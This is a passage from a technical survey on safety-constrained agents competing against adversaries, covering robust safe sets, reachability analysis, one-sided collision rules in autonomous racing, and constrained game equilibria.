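In the repeated games of the last section, every round began from the same position. In most competitions, positions carry over from one moment to the next. A car that a rival has squeezed against the barrier is still there a moment later, with fewer ways out. The opponent can therefore steer play into a state where the agent must risk a violation or give up the win, without having to cause a violation directly. An agent that foresees this may have to yield position much earlier.

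### The robust safe set

To keep a hard constraint, the agent must avoid both failure states, such as collisions, and states from which it can't be sure of avoiding failure, such as heading for a wall too fast to stop. Xiong, Du and Huang (2023), in *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning with Step-wise Violation Constraints*, call the second kind "potentially unsafe". An opponent creates more of these states, because the agent must allow for everything the opponent might do.

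The robust safe set, written $\Omega$ here, contains the states from which the agent can avoid failure for ever, whatever the opponent does. Wu and colleagues define the safe actions in a state $s$ as those that are certain to keep play inside the set for every opponent action $b$:

$$A_{\text{safe}}(s)=\{a : P(\Omega\mid s,a,b)=1\ \text{for every } b\}.$$

An agent that starts inside the set and takes only safe actions never fails. The definition looks circular, because the safe actions depend on the set, and a state belongs to the set only if it has a safe action. With finitely many states, a short algorithm finds both:

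1. Start with all the states that are not failure states.
2. Delete every state in which no action is certain to keep play among the remaining states, whatever the opponent does.
3. Repeat step 2 until a round deletes nothing.

After $k$ rounds, the survivors are exactly the states from which the agent can avoid failure for at least $k$ steps, according to a proof in *GenSys* (2021), which describes a tool for designing controllers. The algorithm therefore never deletes a state that the agent could have defended. It must also stop, since every round except the last removes at least one state. (With infinitely many states it may run for ever.)

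The same computation can also start from the failure states. *Synthesising Succinct Strategies in Safety Games* (2014) collects the states from which the opponent can force failure in at most one step, then two, and so on until the collection stops growing. The remaining states are safe. *Partial Solvers for Generalized Parity Games* (2019) notes that when players take turns, the running time is proportional to the number of possible moves. Any game small enough to write out in full is therefore easy to solve in this sense.

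A hard constraint makes no exception for rare events, so an outcome with a probability of one in a million counts as much as a deliberate attack by an opponent. Xiong and colleagues apply the deletion rule to a single agent in a random environment, where they delete a state if every action has some probability, however small, of leading to a deleted state.

### A threat that the opponent need not carry out

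In a game with four states, the agent starts at A and its goal is B, where it is permanently safe. At A, the agent can stay or go, while the opponent can press or idle. If the agent goes and the opponent presses, play moves to C, where the opponent can force play into the failure state F.

| State | Agent's action | Next state if the opponent is idle | Next state if the opponent presses |
|---|---|---|---|
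| A | stay | A | A |
| A | go | B | C |
| B | any | B | B |
| C | any | C | F |

The algorithm starts with A, B and C. In the first round it deletes C, because pressing there leads to F whatever the agent does. It keeps B, which play never leaves, and A, where staying is safe. In the second round, going from A might lead to C, which is now deleted, but staying keeps play at A, so the algorithm deletes nothing more and stops. The robust safe set is A and B, and the only safe action at A is to stay.

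The agent is now perfectly safe but never scores. It would stay at A even against an opponent that never pressed, because the rule requires safety against every action the opponent could take, and the winning action is unsafe if the opponent presses.

An opponent that always pressed would keep an unconstrained agent from B as well, so the constraint doesn't lower the reward the agent can guarantee in this game. It does save the opponent effort. An unconstrained agent can score whenever the opponent fails to press, so the opponent has to keep pressing, but it can stay idle throughout against the constrained agent. This is an advantage if pressing uses fuel or puts the opponent at risk too.

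The effect can spread to states far from the failure. Suppose the agent could not stay at A and had to go. The algorithm would then delete A in the second round, although failure is still two moves away. If another state led only to A, the algorithm would delete that state in the third round. An opponent with one strong move near a failure state can therefore close off positions many steps earlier, and a careful agent will avoid them without any visible contest.

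### What happens outside the set

Once play leaves the robust safe set, the agent can no longer rule out a violation. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Dual Robustness* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2023) makes the stronger claim that, outside the set, some adversary can drive the system into violation whatever policy the agent follows. The paper's safety measure is based on the worst run that could occur, so for an agent that chooses at random, the claim means that a violation is possible, not certain.

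When both players move at once, an agent can improve its chances of staying safe by being unpredictable. Suppose that in some state each player picks left or right, and the agent fails if the choices match. An opponent that sees or can predict the agent's choice can force a failure immediately. If the opponent has to guess, an agent that chooses by coin toss survives each step with probability one half. The state lies outside the robust safe set in both cases, because neither left nor right is safe against every opponent action. *Strategy Improvement for Concurrent Safety Games* (2008) states the general result that the best safety strategy never needs randomness in turn-based games but may need it when players move simultaneously.

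Researchers disagree about what an agent should do once it is outside the set. Li and colleagues have it abandon the reward and minimize the violation. Xiong and colleagues have it pursue reward and ignore safety costs, reasoning that no action there is completely safe. In *State-Constrained Zero-Sum Differential Games with One-Sided Information* (Ghimire, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), a violation carries an infinite penalty, so the constrained player resigns. What an opponent gains by pushing the agent out depends on which response the agent uses. If the agent abandons the reward, the opponent wins the game. If the agent pursues only reward, pushing it out may backfire on an opponent that only wants to win, though it still serves a saboteur.

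An agent that has to learn the rules may also be wrong about which actions are safe. Xiong and colleagues' algorithm initially treats every action as safe, and adds a state to an action's possible outcomes only after the action has led to it. For a single agent, total violation grows no faster than about the square root of the number of steps. In the four-state game, however, an opponent that never pressed while the agent was learning would leave it with no evidence that going was dangerous.

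### The doorway game with an average limit

The doorway game shows another way a hard constraint can keep the agent from winning. The agent can always yield in the contested state, so both states belong to the robust safe set and only pushing is unsafe. The agent may still take the fast route, but as calculated earlier, an agent that cannot push does best to take the side route, which guarantees 0.4.

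In the endlessly repeated version, a limit $d$ between 0 and 1 on the average cost raised this guarantee to $0.4+0.6d$. The agent can secure the same amount in a single round by taking the fast route with probability $d$ and the side route otherwise, and pushing whenever it meets a block. The fast route then earns 1 whatever the opponent does. The expected cost is $d$ times the probability of a block, so it never exceeds $d$. With a limit of 0.3, the agent guarantees itself 0.58.

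No policy that respects the limit can guarantee more. Suppose the opponent always blocks, and let $p$ be the probability that the agent takes the fast route and $x$ the probability that it takes the fast route and pushes. Each push costs 1, so $x\le d$, and obviously $x\le p$. The expected reward is then

$$x+0.4(1-p)\;\le\;x+0.4(1-x)\;=\;0.4+0.6x\;\le\;0.4+0.6d.$$

The value of a single round is therefore exactly $0.4+0.6d$.

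The Lagrange multiplier $\lambda$ is again 0.6. With each unit of cost penalized by $\lambda$, pushing through a block is worth $1-\lambda$ and the side route is worth 0.4, so at 0.6 a blocked agent is indifferent between its two useful options. Below 0.6 the agent would always push and exceed its cost limit, and above 0.6 it would never push and would leave its allowed cost unused.

A looser limit helps the agent only because the opponent blocks. When the opponent always blocks, the agent loses 0.6 in value for each unit by which its limit falls short of what it needs to push every time. At a limit of 0.3, the shortfall is 0.7, so the agent loses $0.6\times0.7=0.42$ compared with the unconstrained value of 1.

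The policy that guarantees 0.58 is cautious and earns only 0.58 even when the opponent never blocks. An agent might prefer to take the fast route every time and push through 30 per cent of the blocks, which also respects the limit. If the opponent blocks with probability $q$, this second policy earns $1-0.7q$, which is more than 0.58 when $q$ is below 0.6. But an opponent that always blocks reduces its earnings to 0.3, so the policy's exploitability is $0.58-0.3=0.28$.

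Over several rounds, the agent can avoid this trade-off by tracking its remaining allowance. Suppose it plays ten rounds and may incur a total cost of at most 3 in any run. Including the remaining allowance in the state and counting any overrun as a failure turns the limit into a hard constraint of the kind discussed above. Pushing is safe while at least one unit remains and unsafe afterwards. The agent takes the fast route and pushes until the allowance is gone, then switches to the side route.

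| Policy (limit of 0.3 per round) | Opponent stays away | Opponent always blocks |
|---|---|---|
| Fast route with probability 0.3, always push | reward 0.58, cost 0 | reward 0.58, cost 0.3 |
| Always fast route, push through 30% of blocks | reward 1, cost 0 | reward 0.3, cost 0.3 |
| Fast route and push until 3 units are gone, then side route | reward 1, cost 0 | reward 0.58, cost 0.3 |

The last policy does at least as well as either of the others in both columns, and it keeps to the limit in every run, not only on average. The opponent reduces the agent's reward most by blocking in the first three rounds, after which the agent earns 0.4 in each of the remaining seven. If the opponent waits until the last three rounds, its blocks don't affect the reward. Using the allowance as early as possible works here because every push is worth the same. In a game where later pushes were worth more,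 the agent would have to decide how much of the allowance to save, and an opponent could try to make it use too much too soon.

### Pursuit and evasion in continuous time

Robots and vehicles move continuously, so an algorithm cannot list their states and delete the unsafe ones one at a time. It usually uses a margin $\ell(x)$ instead, such as the distance to the nearest obstacle, which is positive when state $x$ is safe and zero or negative when it is a failure. The safety value of a state is the smallest margin that will occur from that state onward if the agent tries to keep the margin large and the opponent tries to make it small.

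In discrete time, this value follows a recursion that Feng, Sahin and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient-Free Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability for Scalable Safety-Critical Control*, use to train neural networks. With $n$ steps to go, it is

$$V_n(x)=\min\Big(\ell(x),\;\max_a\min_b V_{n-1}\big(f(x,a,b)\big)\Big),\qquad V_0(x)=\ell(x),$$

where $f(x,a,b)$ is the next state. In the four-state game, a margin of 1 at A, B and C and of −1 at F reproduces the deletion algorithm exactly. The value of C falls to −1 after one step of the recursion, while A and B keep a value of 1.

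As the time steps shrink to zero, the recursion becomes the Hamilton–Jacobi–Isaacs equation. For a system that moves according to $\dot x=f(x,a,b)$, with $\tau$ the time remaining, it reads

$$\max\Big\{\partial_\tau V-\max_a\min_b \nabla V\cdot f(x,a,b),\;\; V-\ell(x)\Big\}=0,\qquad V(0,x)=\ell(x).$$

A state's value is either its current safety margin or a lower margin that play will reach later. In the second case, the value changes with $\tau$ at a rate set by both players' best moves. States with a value of zero or below form the backward reachable tube, from which the opponent can force a failure within the time remaining. With an infinite horizon, the states outside the tube form the robust safe set.

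A standard test case has one aircraft trying to avoid another that is trying to hit it. Far from the pursuer, the evader can move freely for now. At the boundary of the tube, the set of states from which the pursuer can force a collision, the evader must immediately turn the right way to stay safe. The pursuer can therefore influence the evader's route without getting close, by bringing it to the boundary at a point where the only safe turn leads away from the evader's destination.

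The aircraft problem involves only safety. Ghimire and colleagues study differential games (continuous-time games) that also have a payoff. The opponent forces a constraint violation if it can, and otherwise makes the constrained player's result as bad as possible. Their example is a simplified one-on-one match-up in American football. The attacker, who is the constrained player, wants to finish closer to a target than the defender does without coming too near the defender. Only the attacker knows which target it is heading for. The game's state has eight dimensions, four for each player. In the solution, the attacker keeps its distance from the defender while heading for the target.

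Ghimire and colleagues prove that such games have a value, even with this hidden information. They assume Isaacs' condition, which means that the rate of change is the same whichever player commits first. The condition holds, for example, when each player steers only its own vehicle.

### Computing the set in high dimensions

The traditional method divides the state space into a grid and solves the equation at every point. For the aircraft problem, *ConDR* (Givens, Johnson and colleagues, 2026) used a grid with 81 points along each of three dimensions, or about 530,000 in all. The same spacing would need about 280 billion points in six dimensions and more than $10^{24}$ in thirteen, which is a common number of dimensions for a drone model.

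Most recent work therefore trains a neural network to approximate the value. DeepReach, a widely used method from 2021, adjusts the network until it nearly satisfies the equation at randomly sampled points. Some error always remains, and DeepReach penalises overestimates and underestimates equally, even though an overestimate can make an unsafe state look safe. Givens and colleagues instead train the network to slightly underestimate the value, and add a term that prevents it from classifying every state as unsafe.

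On a six-dimensional version of the aircraft problem, where the correct answer is known from the three-dimensional solution, DeepReach misclassified 1.2 per cent of the unsafe states as safe, while the cautious method misclassified 0.06 per cent. But the cautious method also misclassified 0.65 per cent of the safe states as unsafe, about twice as many as DeepReach.

These small errors can still cause collisions against a trained pursuer. In tests by Givens and colleagues, an aircraft flew straight until the network classified its state as unsafe, then made the evasive turn the network recommended. Every run started from a truly safe state, so perfect evasion would have avoided every collision. The aircraft collided in 7.8 per cent of runs with the cautious method and 9.8 per cent with DeepReach, compared with 16 per cent when it never evaded.

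When the agent and its adversary learn together, each must adapt to an opponent that keeps changing, and errors build up over long horizons, as Feng and colleagues explain. *MADR* (2025) adds simulated runs against an adversary to DeepReach's training. Its results come close to the exact solution in low dimensions, and its policies beat those of earlier methods in pursuit and evasion. But in tests by Givens and colleagues, it misclassified 2 to 2.7 per cent of unsafe states as safe, more than plain DeepReach did.

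Learning methods often add a discount factor to stabilize training. According to *Contract2Reach* (Lee, Lee et al., 2026), this slightly changes the problem, and the answer is accurate only if the factor is close to 1, where training becomes less stable. *Contract2Reach* instead gets stability from how it divides up time and space. It tests the method in up to 40 dimensions, but its formulation has no opponent.

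Much of the high-dimensional evidence has the same weakness. Feng and colleagues test up to 80 dimensions, and their method wrongly accepts about 2 per cent of the states it should reject. But that test uses a network with a special structure that makes the exact answer available, and a solver designed for a single player did about as well. The nine- and thirteen-dimensional tests by Givens and colleagues have neither an adversary nor a known correct answer. Wu and colleagues train against an adversary, on robots whose controllers receive 62 measurements, but their training method provably converges only to a local solution, which may differ from the true robust safe set.

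*A Quantitative Approach to Reach-Avoid Reachability Analysis for Discrete-Time Nonlinear Control Systems* (2025) points out that neural approximations generally come with no guarantee of correctness. Statistical checks can partly substitute for one. Givens and colleagues sample 200,000 points and obtain an error bound that holds, with 99.9 per cent confidence, for at least 99 per cent of points drawn in the same way. However, their proof of safety needs a bound that holds everywhere. This gap may be tolerable if disturbances are random, but an opponent can search for any points where the bound fails and steer play there.

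## What does a rival gain when only one side is bound?

The opponents in the last two sections had no cost limit of their own. Some of their gains came from that freedom, but others would have been available to any skilled rival. Separating the two requires comparing the same contest with and without a limit on the rival. Racing suits this comparison because a collision always involves two cars, and the rules can make either or both responsible for avoiding it.

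### Two cars and three paths

Liniger and Lygeros (2017), in *A Non-Cooperative Game Approach to Autonomous Racing*, model two miniature cars, one just ahead of the other. Each car chooses one of a few short paths, and its payoff is how far along the track it gets, in metres. A car that leaves the track gets −10 instead, and a car responsible for avoiding a collision gets −1 if one happens. Every path that stays on the track has a payoff above zero, so no gain in distance can make up for these penalties, which work like hard constraints.

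In the *sequential game*, only the follower (the car behind) loses from a collision. In the *cooperative game* both cars do, although each still cares only about its own distance. In the example that Liniger and Lygeros give, each car can go left, go straight or take a path that leaves the track. These are the payoffs in the cooperative game, with the leader's first:

| | Follower goes left | Follower goes straight | Follower leaves the track |
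|---|---|---|---|
| Leader goes left | 0.83, 0.81 | 0.83, 0.86 | 0.83, −10 |
| Leader goes straight | 0.88, 0.81 | −1, −1 | 0.88, −10 |
| Leader leaves the track | −10, 0.81 | −10, 0.86 | −10, −10 |

The sequential game differs in a single number. If both cars go straight, they still collide, but the leader gets 0.88 instead of −1.

In a pure Nash equilibrium, each car makes a definite choice and neither can gain by changing only its own. The cooperative game has two such equilibria. In one, the leader goes straight and the follower goes left, which gives the leader 0.88 and the follower 0.81. In the other, the leader goes left and the follower goes straight, which gives the leader 0.83 and the follower 0.86. In both, the car going left can't do better by switching to straight, because the cars would collide.

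The second equilibrium disappears in the sequential game. The leader now earns 0.05 more by going straight than by going left, whatever the follower does, so it always goes straight and the follower has to go left.

The next table extends the comparison to every way of assigning responsibility. Liniger and Lygeros identify the equilibria in the first two rows. The last two rows are calculated from their matrices.

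| Who must avoid the collision | Pure equilibria (leader's payoff, follower's payoff) |
|---|---|
| Both cars | (0.88, 0.81) and (0.83, 0.86) |
| Only the follower | (0.88, 0.81) |
| Only the leader | (0.83, 0.86) |
| Neither car | (0.88, 0.86), with a collision |

When only one car has to avoid collisions, the other gets its preferred outcome, whether it is in front or behind. The follower can guarantee itself 0.81 by going left, and no more than that, whether or not the leader must also avoid collisions. When only the follower is constrained, it loses the chance of getting 0.86. The leader can guarantee itself 0.88 without the constraint but only 0.83 with it.

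Liniger and Lygeros prove a general version of this result. Games with constrained players don't always have an equilibrium, but the cooperative game has a collision-free one whenever some pair of paths keeps the cars apart and on the track. If the follower also has a safe reply to the leader's fastest path, the equilibria of the sequential game are exactly the cooperative equilibria with the highest payoff for the leader. The same outcomes arise if both cars must avoid collisions but the leader announces its path first. In these positions, the leader gains as much from being unconstrained as from being able to commit to a path before the follower chooses.

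The two games play out differently when the leader's fastest path leaves the follower no safe reply. In that case, a leader that must avoid collisions picks another path that leaves the follower some room, while a leader without that constraint still takes the fastest path.

### What the difference does to a race

Liniger and Lygeros also simulated 500 races under each set of rules. The cars started at most 20 cm apart and drove for 40 seconds, or about four laps. They had the same engine, brakes and tyres, but one drove cautiously and braked earlier into curves, while the other drove more aggressively. Both cars chose new paths every 20 milliseconds, and whichever car was ahead then counted as the leader. A third version, the blocking game, made both cars avoid collisions but gave a bonus for being ahead at the end of each short plan.

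| | Only the follower avoids collisions | Both avoid collisions | Both avoid collisions, with a bonus for being ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overtaking manoeuvres | 113 | 857 | 414 |
| Races with at least one | 106 | 309 | 220 |
| Races in which the car that started ahead finished ahead | 384 | 292 | 329 |
| Wins for the cautious car / the aggressive car | 344 / 156 | 88 / 412 | 193 / 307 |
| Mean distance driven | 82.89 m | 82.49 m | 82.53 m |
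| Collision probability | 0.00542 | 0.00459 | 0.00528 |

Overtaking was more than seven times as common (857 versus 113) when the leader also had to avoid collisions. The leader chose first in all three versions, so by the theorem above, the first two could differ only in positions where the leader's fastest path left the follower no safe reply. The whole difference therefore comes from those positions, where a constrained leader made room that the follower could use to pass.

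Which driving style won also depended on which cars had the constraint. The aggressive car won 412 of the 500 races when both cars had it, but only 156 when the follower alone had it. Liniger and Lygeros attribute this to the layout of the track, which allowed the cautious car to prevent nearly all overtaking if it could ignore the car behind. The average distances differed by less than half a metre, so freedom from the constraint helped a car hold its position much more than it increased its speed.

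Ignoring the follower even worked better than trying to block it. The blocking game was designed to discourage overtaking, yet it had almost four times as many overtaking manoeuvres as the sequential game. Liniger and Lygeros conclude that neglecting the follower seems to be the most efficient way to block, but that it carries the highest risk of a collision. The evidence for the higher collision risk is weaker. The sequential game's reported collision probability was about 18 per cent higher than the cooperative game's, but the paper doesn't define this probability. It can't be the share of races with a collision, because none of the figures for the three games corresponds to a whole number of races out of 500. Some collisions also came from small steering errors unrelated to the choice of game.

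A designer might also choose the one-sided version because it is faster to compute. When only the follower avoids collisions, the program needs to check the follower's paths against just one of the leader's, which took 1.2 milliseconds on average. Checking every pair of paths in the cooperative game took 337 milliseconds, far too long for a car that has to choose again every 20 milliseconds.

### Getting in the way on purpose

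The leader in the sequential game blocks the follower by ignoring it. A racer can also block deliberately, by calculating how much its position hinders a rival that has to keep its distance. *A Real-Time Game Theoretic Planner for Autonomous Two-Player Drone Racing* (Spica, Falanga and colleagues, 2018) presents a planner that makes this calculation 20 times a second.

Each drone's objective is to finish its planning period as far ahead of the other as possible, so it gains by increasing its own progress or reducing its rival's. The rival's progress depends only on the rival's own path, but the drones must stay a minimum distance apart, so one drone's path affects which paths the other can take.

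To see how, reduce each drone's plan to a single number. The rival chooses $x$ to maximise its progress $s(x)$, while the planner's own drone is at position $c$. The constraint is $\gamma(x,c)\le 0$, and suppose that it holds with equality, meaning that the rival is flying as close as it may. Let $x^*$ be the rival's best choice and $s^*$ the progress it brings. If $c$ changes slightly, the rival's best progress changes at the rate

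$$\frac{ds^*}{dc}=s'(x^*)\,\frac{dx^*}{dc}.$$

Because $x^*$ is optimal, $s'(x^*)=\mu\,\partial\gamma/\partial x$, where $\mu$ is the rival's Lagrange multiplier. The rival must also keep $\gamma$ at zero as $c$ changes, which means that

$$\frac{\partial\gamma}{\partial x}\,\frac{dx^*}{dc}+\frac{\partial\gamma}{\partial c}=0.$$

Combining the three equations gives

$$\frac{ds^*}{dc}=-\mu\,\frac{\partial\gamma}{\partial c}.$$

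The rival's loss is therefore its multiplier times the rate at which the planner's movement tightens the constraint. Spica and colleagues prove the same formula for complete paths.

For example, suppose the minimum distance is 0.8 m, as in their simulations, and the rival is behind, flying along the edge of the track, so it can't move any further to that side. Its path runs 0.48 m to the side of the planner's drone. To stay 0.8 m away, it must stop 0.64 m short of being level, since $0.48^2+0.64^2=0.8^2$. If the minimum distance were 1 cm shorter, the rival could get $0.8/0.64=1.25$ cm further, so $\mu=1.25$. For each centimetre that the planner's drone moves towards the edge, the distance between the drones shrinks by $0.48/0.8=0.6$ cm, so the rival loses $1.25\times0.6=0.75$ cm of progress.

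The planner adds this effect to its own objective. If $\theta_i$ is its path, $s_i(\theta_i)$ its own progress and $s_j^*(\theta_i)$ the most progress its rival can make in response, it maximises

$$s_i(\theta_i)-\alpha\,s_j^*(\theta_i).$$

Spica and colleagues describe $\alpha$ as an aggressiveness factor. It sets how much progress the planner will give up to hold its rival back. At $\alpha=0$ the planner ignores the rival's progress and flies as far as it can. At $\alpha=1$ it values a centimetre lost by the rival as much as a centimetre gained by itself, so in the example it would accept any sideways move that loses it less than 0.75 cm of progress per centimetre moved. At $\alpha=2$ the limit is 1.5 cm.

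If the rival has enough room, its constraint is inactive and $\mu$ is zero. Moving towards the rival then does not hinder it, so the extra term is zero for every value of $\alpha$ and the planner does best to fly as fast as possible.

The planner's own drone must also stay at least 0.8 m away, which limits the tactic. It can't squeeze a rival that is already at that distance, so it has to move into the rival's path earlier, while there is still room. A drone without the constraint could move across at any time and leave the rival to avoid the collision.

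Neither drone knows the other's plan, so the planner computes its own best path and the rival's in turn, each time treating the other path as fixed, for a set number of rounds. Spica and colleagues prove that if $\alpha$ is small enough and the two paths stop changing, the paths satisfy necessary conditions for a Nash equilibrium.

Spica and colleagues tested their new planner against a conventional one that assumes its rival will fly straight ahead at top speed. They ran 150 races for each pairing, with a drone that could reach 0.6 m/s starting behind one that could reach 0.5 m/s. When the slower drone used the new planner, it kept its lead in the vast majority of races (they don't give an exact figure). Towards the end, it often moved sideways across the track to block. The conventional planner often made room because it predicted that its rival would fly on regardless of collisions. Both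 drones had the same constraint, but only the new planner took account of how the other drone would react, which was enough to give it a one-sided advantage.

When the faster drone used the new planner, it overtook in only about 30 per cent of races. It flew further sideways than necessary because the planner predicted that the rival would block, as the faster drone would have in its position, and the rival did not.

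These results don't show how much of the defender's success came from blocking. Even the conventional planner kept its lead in about 70 per cent of races when it flew the slower drone, so starting ahead was itself a large advantage. The attacker's overcaution explains part of that 70 per cent. Racing two conventional planners against each other would have given a cleaner baseline, but Spica and colleagues did not do this. A third method, which reacted to its surroundings without planning ahead, lost every race, but mainly because it took curves badly.

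### Who is at fault?

Making both sides avoid collisions creates a coordination problem, even if it might seem fairer. In the three-path example, each car prefers a different equilibrium. If each assumes it will get the one it prefers, both go straight and collide. In another of Liniger and Lygeros's examples, the cars can collide even in equilibrium, because each has chosen a path from which it can't avoid the collision by itself. They resolve the first problem with "rules of the road", agreed before the race, which select the equilibrium with the highest payoff for the leader.

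Rules about fault have the same effect because they set in advance who has to give way. *Does bilevel optimization result in more competitive racing behavior?* (Cinar and Laine, 2024) makes the car behind responsible for avoiding a collision, with responsibility shared when the two cars are side by side. *Hierarchical Control for Head-to-Head Autonomous Racing* (Thakkar, Samyal and colleagues, 2022) requires a car directly behind another to keep a larger safety distance. Either rule makes the constraint partly or wholly one-sided, and each driver can influence which car it binds by changing position.

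On its own, a rule that makes the car behind responsible for avoiding collisions would let the leader weave from side to side and make safe overtaking impossible. Thakkar and colleagues therefore limit how many times a car may change lanes on a straight. The limit makes blocking harder but doesn't prevent it. In one of their simulated races, the car in front moved one lane to the left before a curve and then back to the right to take the inside line, without exceeding the limit. To avoid a collision, the car behind had to swing wide, and it fell further back.

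A driver can also game the interaction in the opposite way, by acting as if it had priority and relying on the other driver to give way. Cinar and Laine tested this with 2,000 random starting positions for each pairing of four planning methods. One method, which can be called assertive, assumes that the rival will react to whatever path the car chooses. Another, which can be called deferential, assumes that the car must react to the rival's path. Each simulation lasted up to 50 steps but ended early if the cars collided or one left the road.

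| Pairing | Average number of steps before the simulation ended |
|---|---|
| Both assertive | 21.0 |
| One assertive, one deferential | 34.5 |
| Both deferential | 47.5 |

Assertive planning helped most against a deferential rival. On a running cost that mainly measures the rival's speed advantage, where lower is better, the assertive car averaged −15.4 thousandths and its rival 17.3, compared with about zero when both were deferential. Cinar and Laine conclude that taking the deferential role is always the safe choice, but that a risk-taking rival can exploit it. However, the running cost includes no penalty for crashing, so the comparison overstates the assertive car's advantage. If a crash meant losing the race, the same tactic might not be worthwhile, especially against another assertive driver.

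Caution led to lost races in the experiments by Thakkar and colleagues as well. Some of their controllers could predict a rival's movements only over a very short time, so the researchers made them keep well clear of other cars, and they often conceded close battles. But the best controller, which won 90 per cent of its races, also had the second-best safety score of the five. It combined a long-range plan, which took the rules about fault and lane changes into account, with a learned driving policy that didn't have to follow the plan exactly.

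### Penalties in Gran Turismo

Human stewards apply rules about fault less predictably than a formula does. Wurman, Barrett and colleagues (2022), in *Outracing champion Gran Turismo drivers with deep reinforcement learning*, faced this problem when they trained GT Sophy, an agent for a realistic PlayStation racing game. Stewards in competitive Gran Turismo races accept some light contact, but they can penalise a driver they consider at fault, and the game then forces that driver to slow down in certain parts of the track. The stewards' judgement depends on context, such as how the contact affected the other car. The agent received data from the game only on whether contact had occurred, not on whether it deserved a penalty.

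Wurman and colleagues first tried to assign blame for each collision and penalise the agent accordingly. The more accurately they tried to assign blame, the more aggressive the agent became, and stewards and test drivers judged the resulting policies much too aggressive. For the final races, they penalised the agent for every collision it was involved in, regardless of fault, and added further penalties for contact that stewards would probably consider unacceptable. This gave the agent a reason to avoid contact even when it would not have been at fault.

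In principle, a rival could exploit GT Sophy's reluctance to collide by driving at it and waiting for it to move. GT Sophy nevertheless won a team competition against four of the world's best players. Its average lap time on one track was about equal to the best recorded human lap, so it could probably concede some contested corners and still win. A slower agent trained with the same penalties might do worse.

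A newsletter article, *Fast and Daring Wins the Race*, says that too high a penalty makes drivers timid and too low a penalty makes them dangerous. Experiments by Wurman and colleagues support the second claim, since their agent became notably more aggressive when they removed parts of the collision penalty. But that comparison didn't include penalties above the final level, so it can't show whether a higher one would have made the agent timid.

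Wurman and colleagues found that agents trained only against the game's own fairly slow drivers became too aggressive, while agents trained against an aggressive opponent became less competitive. They measured this in races between teams of four, comparing each team's score with its number of questionable collisions. Sufficiently aggressive training opponents can therefore make an agent less competitive without any change in its penalties.

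Even with a mixed set of opponents, assigning fault for collisions created a weakness that games such as chess don't have. Wurman and colleagues point out that one driver's poor choice can cause the stewards to penalise another. For example, a human may brake for a difficult corner a fraction of a second earlier than the agent would. If the agent is following and hasn't learned to expect this, it hits the other car from behind and gets the penalty. An agent trained only against copies of itself was unprepared because the copies all braked at the same point. Wurman and colleagues describe early braking as an honest mistake, but a rival could do it deliberately, and a rule that blames the car behind would make the tactic more attractive.

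Some situations also arose too rarely for the agent to learn from them. The agent can practice overtaking from another car's slipstream, for instance, only when a rival stays in front of it on a long straight. If every such rival in training drives on the right, the agent learns to pass only on the left, and a human can block it by driving on the left. Wurman and colleagues asked a retired competitive driver to identify the situations likely to decide a race, then placed the agent in variations of them throughout training.

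### Pedestrians and automated cars

Pedestrians may have a similar advantage over automated cars. In *Pedestrians, Autonomous Vehicles, and Cities*, published online in 2016, Adam Millard-Ball models a crosswalk as a game of chicken, in which each side wants the other to give way but the worst outcome is that neither does. According to UC Santa Cruz, where he taught, the model suggests that pedestrians will be able to "act with impunity" because automated cars are risk-averse by design. The Drive's *How Pedestrians Will Destroy the Autonomous Car* quotes his argument that pedestrians need only behave unpredictably or step into the street to make such a car slow down. Planetizen's *Playing Chicken with Autonomous Vehicles* notes that this works only if the car can see them early enough and is going slowly enough to stop. Millard-Ball also expects the disadvantage to slow automated cars down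 in cities and perhaps discourage their adoption. These are predictions from a model, and only observation on real streets can show how far pedestrians will go.

### When the constraint costs little

A one-sided constraint does no harm while it is inactive, as the multiplier of zero in the drone race showed. The same is true in a car-racing example from Liniger and Lygeros. The follower can overtake on a path that takes it 0.90 m, while the leader's fastest path takes it 0.88 m, and the two paths don't collide. The leader could swerve to block the follower, which would reduce its own distance to 0.85 m and the follower's to 0.81 m. Whichever car finishes ahead also gets a bonus of 0.5.

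If both cars must avoid collisions and choose at the same time, the only pure equilibrium is that the leader goes straight and the follower overtakes. Swerving into an overtaking car would cause a collision, which the leader also wants to avoid. The matrices also imply that freeing the leader from the constraint does not change this outcome, because its reward is highest when it goes straight, whatever the follower does, and the follower can still overtake safely. To block the follower, the leader must commit to swerving before the follower chooses, and the follower must know that it has committed.

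Even an active constraint may reduce an agent's payoff only slightly if the agent has a good alternative. In the three-path example, the follower that has to go left gives up 0.05 m out of 0.86 m, or about 6 per cent. The equilibrium that favours the follower can also return if the leader faces a collision penalty, even one smaller than the follower's. The leader's payoff without any penalty is 0.88, and a modest penalty that brings its payoff from a collision below 0.83 makes going left its best reply to a follower that goes straight.

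A rival's fear of a collision protects the agent only if the agent might actually refuse to yield. The doorway game shows why. Suppose that each push through a block now costs the opponent $k$, in addition to the reward that the agent gains. As in one of the last section's policies, the agent always takes the fast route and pushes through only a fraction $x$ of the blocks. If the opponent stays away, it concedes a reward of 1. If it blocks, it concedes $x$ on average and loses a further $kx$ from the pushes. The opponent therefore prefers to stay away when

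$$(1+k)\,x>1.$$

If $k$ is 10, pushing through a tenth of the blocks is enough, because $11\times0.1=1.1$, and it keeps the agent within an average limit of 0.1. An opponent that understands the policy stays away, and the agent earns the full reward of 1 without any collisions. But the policy is still exploitable. An opponent that blocks anyway, because it doesn't know about the threat or cares more about winning than about collisions, holds the agent to 0.1 instead of the 0.46 it could have guaranteed.

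An agent with a limit of zero can't make this threat. It never pushes, so $x$ is zero and the opponent loses nothing by blocking, however large $k$ is. Millard-Ball's pedestrians are in the same position as this opponent. A collision would be far worse for them than for the car, but they can ignore the danger if they are sure the car will stop. They can't be sure of that with a human driver, who, as Planetizen points out, may be drunk or distracted.

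## Do games with constrained players have equilibria, and can they be computed?

The car races in the last section were small enough to list every equilibrium in a table. For larger games, researchers need theorems about when an equilibrium exists and algorithms that find one. The usual theorems for Markov games assume that each player chooses from a fixed set of policies. This assumption fails when an agent has a cost limit and its cost depends on both players' policies.

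### The opponent changes what is allowed

Let $\Pi_d(\nu)$ be the set of policies that keep the agent within its limit against an opponent who plays $\nu$:

$$\Pi_d(\nu)=\{\pi : J_c(\pi,\nu)\le d\}.$$

In the doorway game with a limit of 0.1, the policy of always taking the fast route and pushing is in this set if the opponent blocks in 5 per cent of rounds, but not if the opponent blocks in half of them.

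*Constrained cost-coupled stochastic games with independent state processes* (Altman, Avrachenkov and colleagues, 2008) defines a constrained Nash equilibrium as a pair of policies that keeps both players within their own cost limits, where any change of policy by one player either breaks that player's own limit or does not benefit that player. The effect of the change on the other player's cost is not part of the definition.

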